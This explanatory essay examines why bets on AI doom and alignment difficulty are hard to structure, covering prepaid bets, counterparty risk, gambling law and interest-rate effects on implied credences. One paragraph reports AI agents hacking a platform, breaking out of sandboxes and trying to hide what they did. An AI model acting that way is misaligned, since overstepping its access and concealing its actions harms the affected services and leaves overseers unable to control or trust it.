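# Why bets on AI doom and on the difficulty of alignment are hard to structure

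## What a bet on AI catastrophe is supposed to show

Several companies are trying to build AI that can do anything a human can do, and the people who follow that effort disagree about whether such AI will kill everyone. Some think that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, will very probably wipe out humanity. Others put the chance far below one percent. The feared outcome is usually called *doom*, which means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over the future, caused by AI. Since 2017, a few of the people who disagree have bet money on the question or tried to. In these bets, the *pessimist* takes the side that expects doom, and the *optimist* takes the other side. A person's *credence* in a claim is the probability they assign to it.

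Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the pessimists' position about as bluntly as anyone. MIRI is a Berkeley nonprofit that has long worked on keeping advanced AI aligned with its makers' intentions. In October 2026, Soares put the chance that humanity has less than a decade left at more than 50%. He has also paid nothing into his retirement account for about ten years, according to Gioino (2026) in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. His estimate rests on a view about *alignment difficulty*, or how hard it is to make highly capable AI systems reliably do what their makers intend. In *The Problem*, a statement of MIRI's case, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals, and that we should expect extinction if researchers build one with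 anything like present methods.

The optimists include Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for the work underlying today's AI. He told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the prospect of extinction does not worry him "at all", but he gave no percentage. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects superintelligence to arrive eventually, but in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) he complains that no pessimist has carefully explained how it would then kill everyone. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project in which AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2030 at less than 0.5%. Any scenario in which AI kills everyone also includes those billion deaths, so the forecasters' chance of extinction from AI by that date cannot be higher.

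People lose nothing by stating numbers like these, and the numbers change over time and in retelling. Evan Hubinger, who heads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he puts the chance of AI killing all humans at over 10% "within the next decade". Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes the post but then treats it as a forecast for 2030, which is six years too early. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% within twenty years and, in April 2024, more than 50%. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, reports that by August 2026 Hinton was at 10 to 20% and told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure is making a wild guess. Hinton may have changed his mind, or he may have been answering different questions. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom" while others include the collapse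 of civilization. Shendruk considers all such figures hunches expressed as percentages.

### What a stake is meant to add

People ask for a bet to make a speaker commit to a claim. The economist Alex Tabarrok summed up the idea in the title of his Marginal Revolution post *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012). The election forecaster Nate Silver had offered a critic a bet on the presidential race, and the public editor of the New York Times, which hosted his blog, thought this unseemly. Tabarrok answered that a bet costs a careless or insincere speaker more than a sincere one, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. He proposed testing Silver's belief in his model, which made Obama a favorite at between 3 and 4 to 1. If Silver meant it, he should have been happy to take *either* side of a modest bet at those odds, with a coin toss deciding which.

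Bryan Caplan, also an economist, has argued for betting longer and taken the argument further. In Econlib's *Bets beat the market epistemically*, he argues that betting makes people clarify their claims and gives them more to lose if they are wrong. He also holds that someone who refuses all bets knows, deep down, that he does not know what he is talking about. Caplan does not think one bet proves much. In Bet On It's *What a Bet Shows*, he compares a single bet to a tennis match, which the weaker player can win by luck, and a long betting record to a ranking. By the time of that post, he had won 14 bets out of 14. He thinks the public should use such rankings to decide which pundits to listen to, since nobody has time to hear them all.

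Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, worried that a duty to bet would become a tax on ideas. Caplan replied, in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?*, that it taxes thinking out loud only when the thinker then refuses to back down under criticism. That seems fair, but only if there is a bet the thinker could reasonably take.

### Odds, terms and evidence

In May 2025, two people on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026, and published the terms as *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*. The one who expects a crash pays $5,000 if there isn't one and receives $25,000 if there is. The *odds* are the ratio of the two stakes, here 5 to 1 against a crash. The *implied probability* is how likely a crash would have to be for neither side to have an edge, here $5,000 divided by the total of $30,000, or 16.67%. Someone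 who thinks a crash is more likely than that should want to bet on it, and someone who thinks it is less likely should want to bet against it.

*Resolution criteria* are the written rules that decide who has won. In this bet, a crash means that at least two of three things happen: OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion, Anthropic's is below $400 million, or the chipmaker Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in some quarter before the deadline. Anyone with the companies' accounts could check whether these conditions were met. Good criteria are often narrower than the disagreement behind them. When the economists Noah Smith and Brad DeLong bet on American inflation in 2012, the terms, which Econlib (2013) reprinted, named the exact government data series and a threshold of 5% over twelve months. They also required that unemployment over the same year not average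 below 6%, so Smith would not have won if high inflation had come with a booming economy.

The *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly an outcome should affect onlookers' beliefs. It is the number of times more probable an event is on one view than on another. Suppose that pessimists give 60% to some event next year and optimists give it 30%. If it happens, the ratio is 2, which counts as one bit of evidence for the pessimists. An onlooker who began with a 10% credence in the pessimists' view (odds of 1 to 9) should move to odds of 2 to 9, or about 18%. An event that both sides think equally probable has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's credence, whatever the size of the bet.

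### Why a bet can mislead even when everyone survives

Smith's bet with DeLong is also the standard example of a bet that reveals nothing about belief. DeLong gave him 50 to 1, so an observer would infer that Smith put the chance of high inflation above about 2%. But Smith had made the opposite bet with another economist, Patrick Chovanec, and had given him only 25 to 1. The stakes were pizza dinners, so Smith would lose one and win one if inflation stayed low, and win 50 and lose 25 if it rose. He could not lose overall, whatever he believed. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), he concludes more generally that a bet may be a hedge against something else the bettor owns or fears, and that people also bet for ego, for fun, or for an excuse to go out for pizza.

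Cowen thinks small personal bets are more like supporting a sports team, where the reward is pride. In a reply that appears alongside Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, he argues that whom people marry and how they spend their money and time are better guides to what they really think. By that standard, Soares's neglected retirement account is better evidence of his beliefs than any $100 wager. But Tabarrok objects that a person's finances reveal only coarse beliefs, because the world can turn out in far more ways than there are assets to hold. Soares's ten years without saving are consistent with expecting to die before retirement, but they don't show whether his credence is 55% or 95%.

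Some honest people also just don't want to bet. Scott Sumner, another economist, explained on Econlib in December 2024 that small wins would not make up for the aggravation, that large stakes would concern his wife as well as him, and that he can't know whether a stranger will pay. This weakens Caplan's inference from refusal to ignorance but doesn't refute it. The inference works best when the bet is cheap, enforceable, and attractive at the odds the speaker has announced. The ordinary bet on doom is neither enforceable nor attractive at those odds.

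### The ordinary bet on doom

Suppose a pessimist and an optimist each stake $100 on whether AI will have killed everyone by the end of 2035, and agree to settle up afterwards.

| | AI has killed everyone | Humanity is still here |
|---|---|---|
| **Pessimist** | wins the bet, collects $0 | pays $100 |
| **Optimist** | loses the bet, pays $0 | collects $100 |

The pessimist's row contains a zero and a loss. With a credence of *p* in doom, the pessimist's expected result is *p* × $0 − (1 − *p*) × $100, which is negative for every *p* short of certainty. At a credence of 60% it comes to minus $40. Longer odds don't help. The optimist can promise a thousand dollars or a million against the pessimist's hundred, and the top left cell stays at zero because there is nobody to pay and nobody to be paid. (If doom means loss of control with people still alive, some money might conceivably change hands,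 though few pessimists would count on it.)

In *Betting on Armageddon Then and Now*, Griswold (2023) recalls a third-grade classmate, a preacher's son, who bet him about five dollars that the world would end before they turned 16. Even in third grade, Griswold saw at once that he would never have to pay. Decades later, a friend offered to bet him $10,000 that AI would cause human extinction within five years, and he noticed that he could not lose that bet either.

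So the tests that Tabarrok and Caplan propose don't reveal what people believe about doom. Silver could offer to take either side of his election bet, but everyone wants the optimist's side of the doom bet, however likely they think doom is, and a coin toss over sides would only decide who is bound to lose. Someone who thinks doom is 95% likely will decline the pessimist's side, and so will someone who thinks it is one in a million, so the likelihood ratio of a refusal is about 1. A track record wouldn't help either, because an optimist who made this bet every year would win every time until the catastrophe, whether the yearly risk was one in a million or one in five.

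### An event and a property

A bet on extinction by a given date would have a clear outcome, but anyone who bet on extinction and won could not spend the winnings. A bet on the difficulty of alignment goes wrong for a different reason. Difficulty is a property of a technical problem rather than an event, so both parties may well be alive and solvent when the bet comes due and still have no agreed way to tell who was right.

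In July 2026, about 700 AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and many of them tried to hide what they had done. Soares told his interviewer that the episode had shown parts of his argument in public. LeCun told Forlini that the agents had done exactly what they were asked to do, and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. A bet on whether agents would break out of a test environment that year would have had a winner, but it would not have settled whether alignment is hard, because Soares's and LeCun's explanations both allow for the breakout.

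Doom and the difficulty of alignment are also logically separate. Even if alignment is extremely hard, governments could prevent doom by stopping the work in time. Bensinger and colleagues say that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe, and Soares does not regard it as inevitable. Alignment could also be easy, and someone could still tell an obedient machine to build a plague. Marcus is optimistic that humanity will avoid extinction, but he also says that the safety work the pessimists have sponsored has produced no demonstrated solution to the core problem. A bet on survival to 2035 would do little to resolve his disagreement with MIRI.

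Anyone who still wants to bet faces several obstacles, in roughly this order. First, the optimist has to pay before the deadline, as Caplan did with MIRI's cofounder Eliezer Yudkowsky in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, and trust the pessimist to repay the money with a premium. Because repayment comes years later, the bet is also a loan, and its odds no longer translate directly into a credence. The two sides then have to define "doom" and "hard to align" in terms a third party could check. A bet on some earlier event would avoid much of this trouble, but the two sides often expect the same things to happen over the next few years. Soares compares his confidence to that of someone watching an amateur play the chess champion Magnus Carlsen, who is sure of the result but doesn't know which piece will deliver mate. Finally, a pessimist may decline to name any near-term event,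 and the optimist has to decide whether the refusal is principled or a sign of a weak theory.

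## Bets that pay the pessimist first, and what makes the loser pay

The pessimist gets nothing from an ordinary bet on doom because the winnings fall due after everyone is dead. A *prepaid bet* avoids this problem by having the optimist give the pessimist money at the start. If doom comes before the deadline, the pessimist has had the use of the money and owes nothing. Otherwise, the pessimist repays it with a premium.

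*Betting on bad futures*, a forum discussion from 2012, illustrates the idea with Alice, who believes that the world will end in about a year, and Bob, who doesn't. Bob gives Alice $100 today, and she promises to pay him $200 after the deadline. If she is right, she gains $100 and he loses $100, and if she is wrong, the reverse happens. These are the payoffs of an ordinary even bet, but Alice gets the $100 up front, so she can spend it before they find out who was right.

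The forum was discussing a proposal by the economist Garett Jones, who had called such a contract an "uninsurance policy" in a guest post for Econlib (2012). The pessimist sells a policy that pays out only if things turn out fine, and gets the premium up front. Jones had in mind people who expected the world to end that year, or the US government to default, or machines to rise up. He thought a promise of $2 in twelve years should be plenty for each dollar received today if the pessimist put up *collateral*, meaning property that the optimist can take if the pessimist doesn't pay. Without collateral, the promise might have to be $4. The optimist is nearly certain that things will be fine, so he sees the deal as an ordinary investment and needs only a little more than the normal return.

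The difference between $2 and $4 compensates the lender for *counterparty risk*, the chance that the loser doesn't pay. A lender who is indifferent between the two promises is acting as if the unsecured borrower had about an even chance of paying. Jones thought the hard part of getting the money was the pessimist's own trustworthiness.

The idea wasn't quite new. One of Jones's readers pointed to Yudkowsky's 2007 post "The Apocalypse Bet", and by 2008 Yudkowsky had apparently agreed to a bet of this kind. A reader of Caplan's blog, who signs as "entirelyuseless", says they paid him $10 that year. Yudkowsky will owe them $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a superintelligent AI that is not aligned and the world is not destroyed. The bet has no deadline, so he keeps the $10 if AI progress stalls for good. It therefore tests whether people would survive a misaligned superintelligence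 much more than when one would arrive.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

In the best-known prepaid bet, made in January 2017, Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100. In return, Yudkowsky agreed to pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, if "nonaligned AI" has not ended the world before January 1, 2030.

Yudkowsky proposed the bet partly as a joke. In a comment under the announcement, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo beating the champion Lee Sedol and one against Donald Trump winning the presidency. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky decided to use Caplan's luck and his own bad luck by betting that the world would end. The terms require Caplan to state this plan in his announcement. Yudkowsky added that the bet did not necessarily reflect a strong view about 2030, though he allowed that people might draw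 conclusions from the fact that survival until then had felt like the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck.

Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms himself. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the surface of the Earth. Yudkowsky wins if none are left there and an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with abilities as broad as a human's) outside human control is diverting most of the resources that humanity could have used across the universe to things of little human value. Yudkowsky says he cares most about what happens to those resources. If it is unclear whether AI has ended the world, an agreed third party will judge mainly by how the resources are being used, but Caplan still wins if any humans remain on the surface. Yudkowsky would therefore owe the $200 even if AI had taken permanent control and left people alive there, which many would call doom.

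Under another clause, which covers misuse, Caplan wins if someone who wanted to end the world in a specific way did so with an AGI under their specific control. He does not win if the builder merely liked the idea of an AGI and released it without controlling what it did, which Yudkowsky says would not surprise him. The distinction matters for deciding who was right about AI, but it can't affect payment, because Caplan couldn't collect after the world ended. Caplan noticed this and said he would have taken the same odds on the end of the world from any cause.

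The terms also stop Yudkowsky from arguing his way out of paying. The world counts as not ended if everyone still seems to be here and nobody definitely knows of anything like an AGI having appeared. He can't object that the survivors are living in a computer simulation, or that an AGI may be deceiving them. If the US government retires its consumer price index or the index becomes unreliable, the two will agree on another measure or ask a third party, so that Caplan gets back twice what he paid after inflation.

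If Caplan dies, his heirs can collect. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes over the debt, but only if that heir inherited more than $200 of value from him. The terms contain nothing else to make Yudkowsky pay. Ted Sanders, a commenter, thought the bet's value depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle. Another reader, Sam, complained that Caplan had ignored Yudkowsky's credit risk, and suggested that this risk was related to how devoted Yudkowsky is to the idea of AI doom. Scott Sumner asked how the arrangement differed from any other loan, and whether he himself would have to repay his mortgage if the world ended.

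Sumner's own answer was that the bet put two prominent intellectuals on record, which he thought was fine. Being on record also makes the lack of security less of a problem, because Yudkowsky would suffer more from the public embarrassment of not paying than from losing $200. The same can't be assumed of much larger debts.

### Greg Colbourn's three bets

Greg Colbourn is the pessimist in the other three bets. He invests in start-ups and cryptocurrency and supports PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In 2024 he thought that AGI was zero to five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom.

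Vasco Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction over the next decade at about one in ten million. He had given 78% of his donations to a fund that mainly supports AI safety, but had come to think that animal welfare was a better cause, and he wanted a bet that would raise money for it. On June 4, 2024, he announced the largest of the four bets. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) sets out the terms. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted by the American consumer price index. Grilo will choose in December 2027 whether the money goes to him or to an organization. If he can't choose, for example because he has died, it goes to the last organization he named, which at the time of the bet was The Humane League, an animal charity.

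The outcome of the bet depends on who is alive, and the agreement does not mention the cause of death. Both men signed it by having their full names typed into the post.

The next arrangement is called a conditional gift instead of a bet. In March 2025, bruce (2025), in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*, reported giving $5,000 to PauseAI US, a charity of Colbourn's choice. Separately, Colbourn promised to give bruce, or a charity of bruce's choice, $3,125 in July 2026 and $4,375 in January 2028. Both amounts rise with inflation, and Colbourn owes each one only if more than a billion biological humans are alive at the time. The total of $7,500 is 1.5 times what bruce gave, whereas Grilo is due to get double. A commenter offered to do the same with half the money and a threshold of five billion people, and guessed that the higher threshold would make little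 difference because a disaster that killed three billion would probably go on to kill most of the rest.

Splitting the repayment has an advantage that bruce doesn't mention. If Colbourn pays the first installment, bruce recovers 62.5% of the gift a year and a half before the rest is due, and if Colbourn doesn't pay, bruce learns of the default early. The world's population in July 2026 was far above a billion, so the first installment fell due. There appears to be no public report of whether Colbourn paid it.

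Colbourn's third bet is with Caplan, who announced it on April 21, 2026, according to the feed of Caplan's *Bet On It*. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan (2026) says that Colbourn (whose name he spells "Colburn") accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. Caplan has paid $250 and is to get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. He thinks this is a much better deal for him than his first bet, because he would double his money in less than four years. He also thinks pessimists should consider the first bet the better deal for him, because AI has developed faster since 2017 than most people expected.

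| Bet | Paid at the start | Owed if humanity survives (plus inflation) | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan–Yudkowsky, January 2017 | $100 | $200 | January 1, 2030 | Not yet due |
| Grilo–Colbourn, June 2024 | €10,000 to PauseAI | €20,000 | January 2028 | Not yet due |
| bruce–Colbourn, March 2025 | $5,000 to PauseAI US | $3,125, then $4,375 | July 2026 and January 2028 | No public report on the first installment |
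| Caplan–Colbourn, April 2026 | $250 | $500 | January 1, 2030 | Not yet due |

There is no public evidence yet on whether pessimists repay. The first serious test will come in January 2028, when Colbourn will owe €20,000 and $4,375, plus inflation.

### Why a sincere pessimist is a poor credit risk

Difficulty with enforcement seems to have limited Colbourn's betting more than any lack of optimists willing to bet with him. Several people offered him similar bets in the comments on Grilo's post, one for up to six figures, and he was willing to bet up to $250,000. He wrote that he was discussing bets of a size similar to Grilo's with a couple of others, but that guaranteeing his payout was proving difficult. bruce also names legal enforceability as a bottleneck.

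A commenter on *Betting on bad futures* raised the underlying problem as soon as Jones made his proposal. If Alice really believes the world is about to end, the commenter argued, she will have spent all her money by the deadline and won't be able to repay Bob. Bob can foresee this, so he never lends to her. Another replied that she would still have her skills and could work off the debt, though she might also declare bankruptcy. A third thought that believing in doom next year was itself evidence that someone shouldn't be trusted with a loan.

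If that's right, the pessimist most likely to repay is one who doesn't believe their own forecast. Someone who says doom is near but privately expects to be alive in 2030 will keep some money to repay the bet. That is a problem for a bet meant to show who is sincere.

A pessimist who has the money to repay may also decide to spend it on something else. A commenter on Grilo's post argued that if you think the world is almost certainly doomed, and that more spending might just save it, it seems crazy to keep money aside for a creditor. The commenter thought it better to spend the money and repair your reputation in the unlikely event that everyone survives. Colbourn, who put the probability of doom at about 60%, rejected this. He said he wouldn't behave that way even at 90%, because people "burning the commons for short term gain" had got the world into this mess.

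Grilo had wondered about the same thing. He expected the world to be about as risky in 2028 as in 2024, so Colbourn would not be much more worried than before and would pay. This doesn't seem very reassuring, because Colbourn will act on his own estimate of the risk, which Grilo thinks has been wrong all along. A pessimist who reaches the deadline alive may decide that he was off by two years and that he could spend the repayment money on the last chance to prevent doom.

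Grilo did allow for some risk of not getting paid. He assumed that his money would otherwise earn 5% a year after inflation, or about 20% over the life of the bet. Since Colbourn had promised him double, he would come out ahead if he got more than 60% of the promised sum. He expected to get 90%, based on what he knew about Colbourn and information Colbourn had shared with him.

One skeptic in the comments thought that Colbourn could have donated his own €10,000, and that if he couldn't afford to, Grilo should worry about Colbourn's finances in four years. Colbourn said that banks wouldn't lend to him because he has no stable income, but that he has significant investments and could sell a rental house in the worst case. He also expected his high-risk investments to more than double if the world survived. They may well do so, but Grilo's payment would then depend on start-ups and cryptocurrency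 as well as on Colbourn's honesty.

### Escrow and collateral

The obvious protection for the optimist is *escrow*, in which a neutral third party holds the money that the pessimist may owe. But this removes the pessimist's reason for making the bet. Suppose that Alice has $1,000 in savings. If Bob pays her $100 and trusts her to pay back $200, she has $1,100 to spend before the deadline. If she has to put the $200 in escrow, she has only $900. The $200 goes to Bob if the world survives and is still in escrow if the world ends. In both cases, Alice has $100 less to spend than she would have had without the bet, before counting any interest, so no level of pessimism could make it attractive to her.

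A commenter on Grilo's post made much the same point to Colbourn, telling him that he would do better to donate a sum to PauseAI than to get it there by locking up twice as much, which he would never see again. Colbourn replied that he planned to hold about half his money for more than five years anyway, because he gave humanity about a 50% chance of lasting that long. That is a reasonable answer for someone who puts the chance of doom at 50%, since he gives up little by locking up money he wasn't going to spend. But someone who puts it at 95% would presumably save much less and so have less to pledge.

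A house is better collateral than cash because its owner can go on using it. One commenter on *Betting on bad futures* objected that Alice would do just as well to sell whatever she had pledged and skip the bet. Another, who had made the same point under Jones's post, replied that she needs somewhere to live until the end, and pledging the house lets her have both the house and the loan. This only helps if she wouldn't otherwise have sold the house to pay for her last years, but most people wouldn't.

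Colbourn could not make this work in practice. One commenter was interested in staking $1,000 to $10,000 with him if something like a building secured the bet. Colbourn had heard from someone who had consulted a lawyer that a court would not enforce such a contract, so he asked whether anyone knew a watertight way to do it.

He also considered *smart contracts*, programs that hold cryptocurrency and release it automatically when their conditions are met. In principle, they suit a bet on doom very well, because the program can pay the optimist on the due date without checking whether humanity has survived. If it hasn't, the payment makes no difference. But the price of cryptocurrency can collapse, so the pessimist has to lock up much more than he owes. To secure $200 against a halving of the price, he would have to put in $400. Colbourn called this massive overcollateralization and pointed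 out that it ties up money the pessimist could use elsewhere, though he would get the excess back at the end. Both sides would also have to trust the program.

### Reputation, donations and a later due date

Colbourn preferred to offer his public reputation as security, which he said he valued more than the amounts at stake. This locks up no money, so the pessimist keeps the full benefit of the prepayment. But Colbourn accepted that he couldn't expect people to take his word for it.

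Reputation also works best among people who know each other, but Colbourn didn't particularly want to bet within his own circle. He and Grilo were both part of the effective altruism community, which takes AI risk fairly seriously. Colbourn had hoped for an opponent who wanted AI development to go faster, because he thought a bet with someone who dismissed the whole problem would send a stronger signal. But such a person has less reason to trust him and fewer mutual friends who could shame him if he didn't pay. Caplan, who scoffs at the idea of AI-driven extinction, is closer to the opponent Colbourn wanted, but he staked only $250.

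Paying in donations made the bet easier for Grilo to accept. He felt that he was making a large donation of a kind he was used to making, which helped him justify the bet to his family. Colbourn's altruistic motive also made him more confident of repayment. For the pessimist, a donation can be worth more than spending the money on a last holiday. Colbourn thought that money given to PauseAI in 2024 could help to prevent doom and was worth far more than twice the amount in 2028. For the optimist, the donation mostly means that he minds less if he is never repaid, as long as he has some sympathy for the pessimist's charity. It doesn't give him a stronger claim on the money.

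The repayment could also fall due a year after the bet is decided. Alice could then spend everything before the deadline and, if she survives, have a year to earn what she owes. The bet would still be decided on the original date, so if doom arrives during the extra year, Bob will have won but will get nothing. The arrangement solves Alice's problem by having Bob lend against her future wages. She has to be willing to spend a year working to repay him, and AI must not have taken the jobs she could do. Installments would spread the burden but would still depend on her earnings.

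### What a court would enforce

The legal position depends on where the parties are. Under the *Gambling Act 2005*, courts in Great Britain can enforce a contract even if it relates to gambling, though they can still refuse if it is unlawful for some other reason. This rule took effect on September 1, 2007, replacing an 1845 provision that made gaming contracts void. Colbourn's rental house is in England, so if the advice he got was right, the obstacle was probably something other than gambling law, such as the rules on lending against property.

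New York is far less friendly to such bets. The New York State Senate's *Illegal wagers, bets and stakes* (2014) makes a wager unlawful if it depends on any "unknown or contingent event whatever", which surely includes the end of the world. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-411*, contracts over money staked this way are void. Under its *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 5-419*, anyone who has paid money on a prohibited bet can sue the winner or a stakeholder to get it back, whether or not they lost. Read literally, these provisions would let an optimist recover his $100 but not collect the $200. A pessimist who had paid the $200 might even be able to sue for its return, and escrow wouldn't protect either of them.

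The North Carolina General Assembly's *Gaming and betting contracts void* extends the ban to contracts to repay or secure money advanced for betting, so a claim on the pessimist's house might be no more enforceable than the bet itself. The state's exception for licensed sports betting doesn't cover bets on extinction.

The gift deed is an attempt to avoid being treated as a bet. A deed is a formal written document, and in English law and legal systems derived from it, a promise made by deed can bind someone who gets nothing in return. On paper, bruce made a gift to a charity, and Colbourn separately promised to make another later if enough people were alive. Tyrone-Jay Barugh supplied the legal template, which bruce shared so that others could use and improve it. Bruce doesn't guarantee that a court would enforce it, and says that it was the most accessible option rather than the most enforceable.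 A judge could still decide that two gifts that depend on each other, one of them conditional on humanity's survival, amount to a bet.

Sumner's joke about his mortgage suggests a simpler approach. No lender can collect a debt if everyone is dead, so the parties could leave doom out of the contract and sign an ordinary loan with a high interest rate. The payments would be the same as in a prepaid bet on extinction, and a court would have no wager to object to. But the loan would have to comply with lending laws, which in some places cap interest rates. A pessimist who wanted to make a public point would also have to explain why borrowing at a high rate is a bet on extinction.

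## What the odds of a prepaid bet reveal about belief

Suppose Bob gives Alice $100 now, and she must pay him $200, adjusted for inflation, in ten years if the world is still here. If interest didn't matter, she would come out ahead only if she put the chance of doom above 50%. But if she can invest the $100 at 3% a year after inflation, it will grow to $134, and she will need only $66 more to repay him. The bet is then worth taking if she puts the chance of doom above 33%.

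The same calculation works for any prepaid bet. Say that the optimist pays 1 now and gets back *k*, in today's money, after *T* years if the world survives. The *real interest rate*, *r*, is the yearly return on lending after inflation, so 1 grows to (1 + *r*)ᵀ by the due date. The pessimist gives doom a probability of *p*, so her average repayment is (1 − *p*)*k*. She gains if this is less than what she could have made with the money, which means that

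*p* > 1 − (1 + *r*)ᵀ / *k*

The right-hand side is her *break-even probability*, the credence at which she is indifferent between taking the bet and declining it. The optimist wants the average repayment to exceed what his money would have earned elsewhere, and he also has to allow for the chance *d* that the pessimist survives but doesn't pay. He gains if

(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*k* > (1 + *r*)ᵀ

Here *p* and *r* are the optimist's own values. The two people may face very different interest rates. For example, Alice might owe 15% on a credit card while Bob earns 2% on government bonds.

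### A bet on interest rates

In the 2017 bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky, *k* is 2 and *T* is almost exactly 13 years. Doubling your money in 13 years takes a return of about 5.5% a year. When he announced the bet, Caplan (2017) wrote that he saw it primarily as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, because at that rate he could double his $100 without Yudkowsky. He thought such high rates very unlikely, though still "vastly more likely" than Yudkowsky's doomsday. Real rates never went above 5% in the historical data that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish discuss, which supports his view that such rates are unlikely.

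For Yudkowsky, the break-even probability depends heavily on the interest rate.

| Real interest rate | What $100 grows to in 13 years | Pessimist's break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 6% | $213 | None (he gains at any credence) |

The $200 can be split into a loan repayment and a wager. At 2% interest, Yudkowsky would owe $129 on an ordinary loan of $100, so he loses only the other $71 for being wrong about doom. At 5%, that loss falls to $11. To infer his credence from the bet, an onlooker therefore has to know his interest rate to within a point or two, and few people could state their own that precisely.

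If the pessimist would otherwise have to borrow at more than 5.5%, the bet is a cheap loan, and even someone who thinks doom is impossible should take the pessimist's side. If Caplan would otherwise have earned 2% and Yudkowsky would otherwise have borrowed at 6%, both would profit from the bet even if they agreed that the world was safe. So a prepaid bet doesn't show that the two people disagree.

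With inflation of 2% a year, the bet would cost Yudkowsky more than a bank loan at 6%. The $200 he would owe Caplan rises with prices, so it would be about $259 in 2030, roughly $45 more than the $213 he would owe a bank after 13 years. One reader who compared the two left out inflation and decided that Caplan had given Yudkowsky a slightly better deal than a bank. The reader emailed Caplan to point out how much the bet resembled a loan. By the reader's account, Caplan replied that he knew all this and that these were the best odds he could get.

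The sums are also too small to put much pressure on anyone. Commenting on Caplan's announcement, Silas Barta mocked the idea that people could prove their sincerity about the most important issues of the day with amounts that were trivial next to their incomes. If Yudkowsky had been certain of survival and could earn 2% a year, the bet would have cost him about $55 in 2017 money, or roughly $4 a year, which plenty of people would pay to publicize a cause.

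### What Colbourn paid

In the 2024 bet with Grilo, Colbourn owes double after 3.67 years, or about 21% a year. At a real interest rate of 5%, his break-even probability was about 40%, and at 2% it was about 46%. The assumed rate matters much less than in the 2017 bet because interest has less time to build up.

His 2026 bet with Caplan also costs about 21% a year and has the same break-even probability of 40% at 5%. His arrangement with bruce costs about the same per year because its first installment was due early enough to offset the smaller premium.

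Yearly rates also let us compare bets of different lengths. If a pessimist pays a yearly rate *i* when her money could earn only *r* elsewhere, she breaks even if the yearly chance of doom is 1 − (1 + *r*)/(1 + *i*). At a real interest rate of 5%, Colbourn's 21% corresponds to a 13% chance of doom every year. Yudkowsky's 5.5% corresponds to about 3% a year if his money could have earned 2% elsewhere, and to less than half a percent if it could have earned 5%.

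Colbourn said he thought humanity had about an even chance of lasting until a little after January 2028, so his credence in doom before the due date was slightly under 50%, above the 40% he needed. But he also expected his own investments to at least double by then if the world survived. At that rate of return, his break-even probability was zero. Grilo's €10,000 saved him from selling €10,000 of his investments to make the same donation, and if those investments doubled, they would cover the debt, ignoring inflation. His agreement to the bet is therefore evidence of a credence above 40% only if his money is valued at the return on ordinary shares rather than the return he hoped for.

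Grilo's side of the bet is even less informative. Under the second formula, with the 5% return and 90% repayment that he assumed, he gains at any credence in doom below about 34%. His estimate for the whole period was less than one in two million, so he would have had good reason to accept the same terms even if he had thought doom several hundred thousand times more likely.

### The apocalypse bet and Robin Hanson's objection

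Yudkowsky ran into this difficulty ten years before his bet with Caplan. In his August 2007 post "The Apocalypse Bet", he wanted to find out when people expected the world to change so drastically that money would stop mattering. He imagined one person who thinks gold will become worthless in 2020 and another who thinks it will in 2030. The second pays the first an ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020, then gets back two ounces a year until 2030. If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the second person never gets the payments back.

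Yudkowsky hoped to build a market in prepaid bets, in which people who expected a late apocalypse would pay people who expected an early one until the early date had passed. He wrote that if the market settled on a date around 2080, he would take as much of that free money as he dared.

The economist Robin Hanson replied that such contracts would only reveal interest rates. An interest rate reflects both how much people prefer to have things sooner and whether they think anyone will really have to repay, and Hanson thought it would be very hard to separate the two. Under Yudkowsky's contract, the person who is paid first owes two ounces of gold for every ounce ten years later, which amounts to borrowing gold at 7.2% a year. Anyone who needed gold at that rate would want that side of the contract, whatever they thought about 2020.

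Yudkowsky suggested that a market whose participants were thinking about superintelligence might set a different interest rate from the ordinary one. Hanson replied that nobody could make participants think about a particular topic, and that they would consider whatever seemed most relevant to the price. Another commenter pointed out that an old hedonist who didn't care about his heirs would gladly take money now and die owing it. Yudkowsky proposed making people's estates liable for the debt, which answers that objection but not Hanson's. He later added a note to the post saying that Hanson had explained why the idea wouldn't work.

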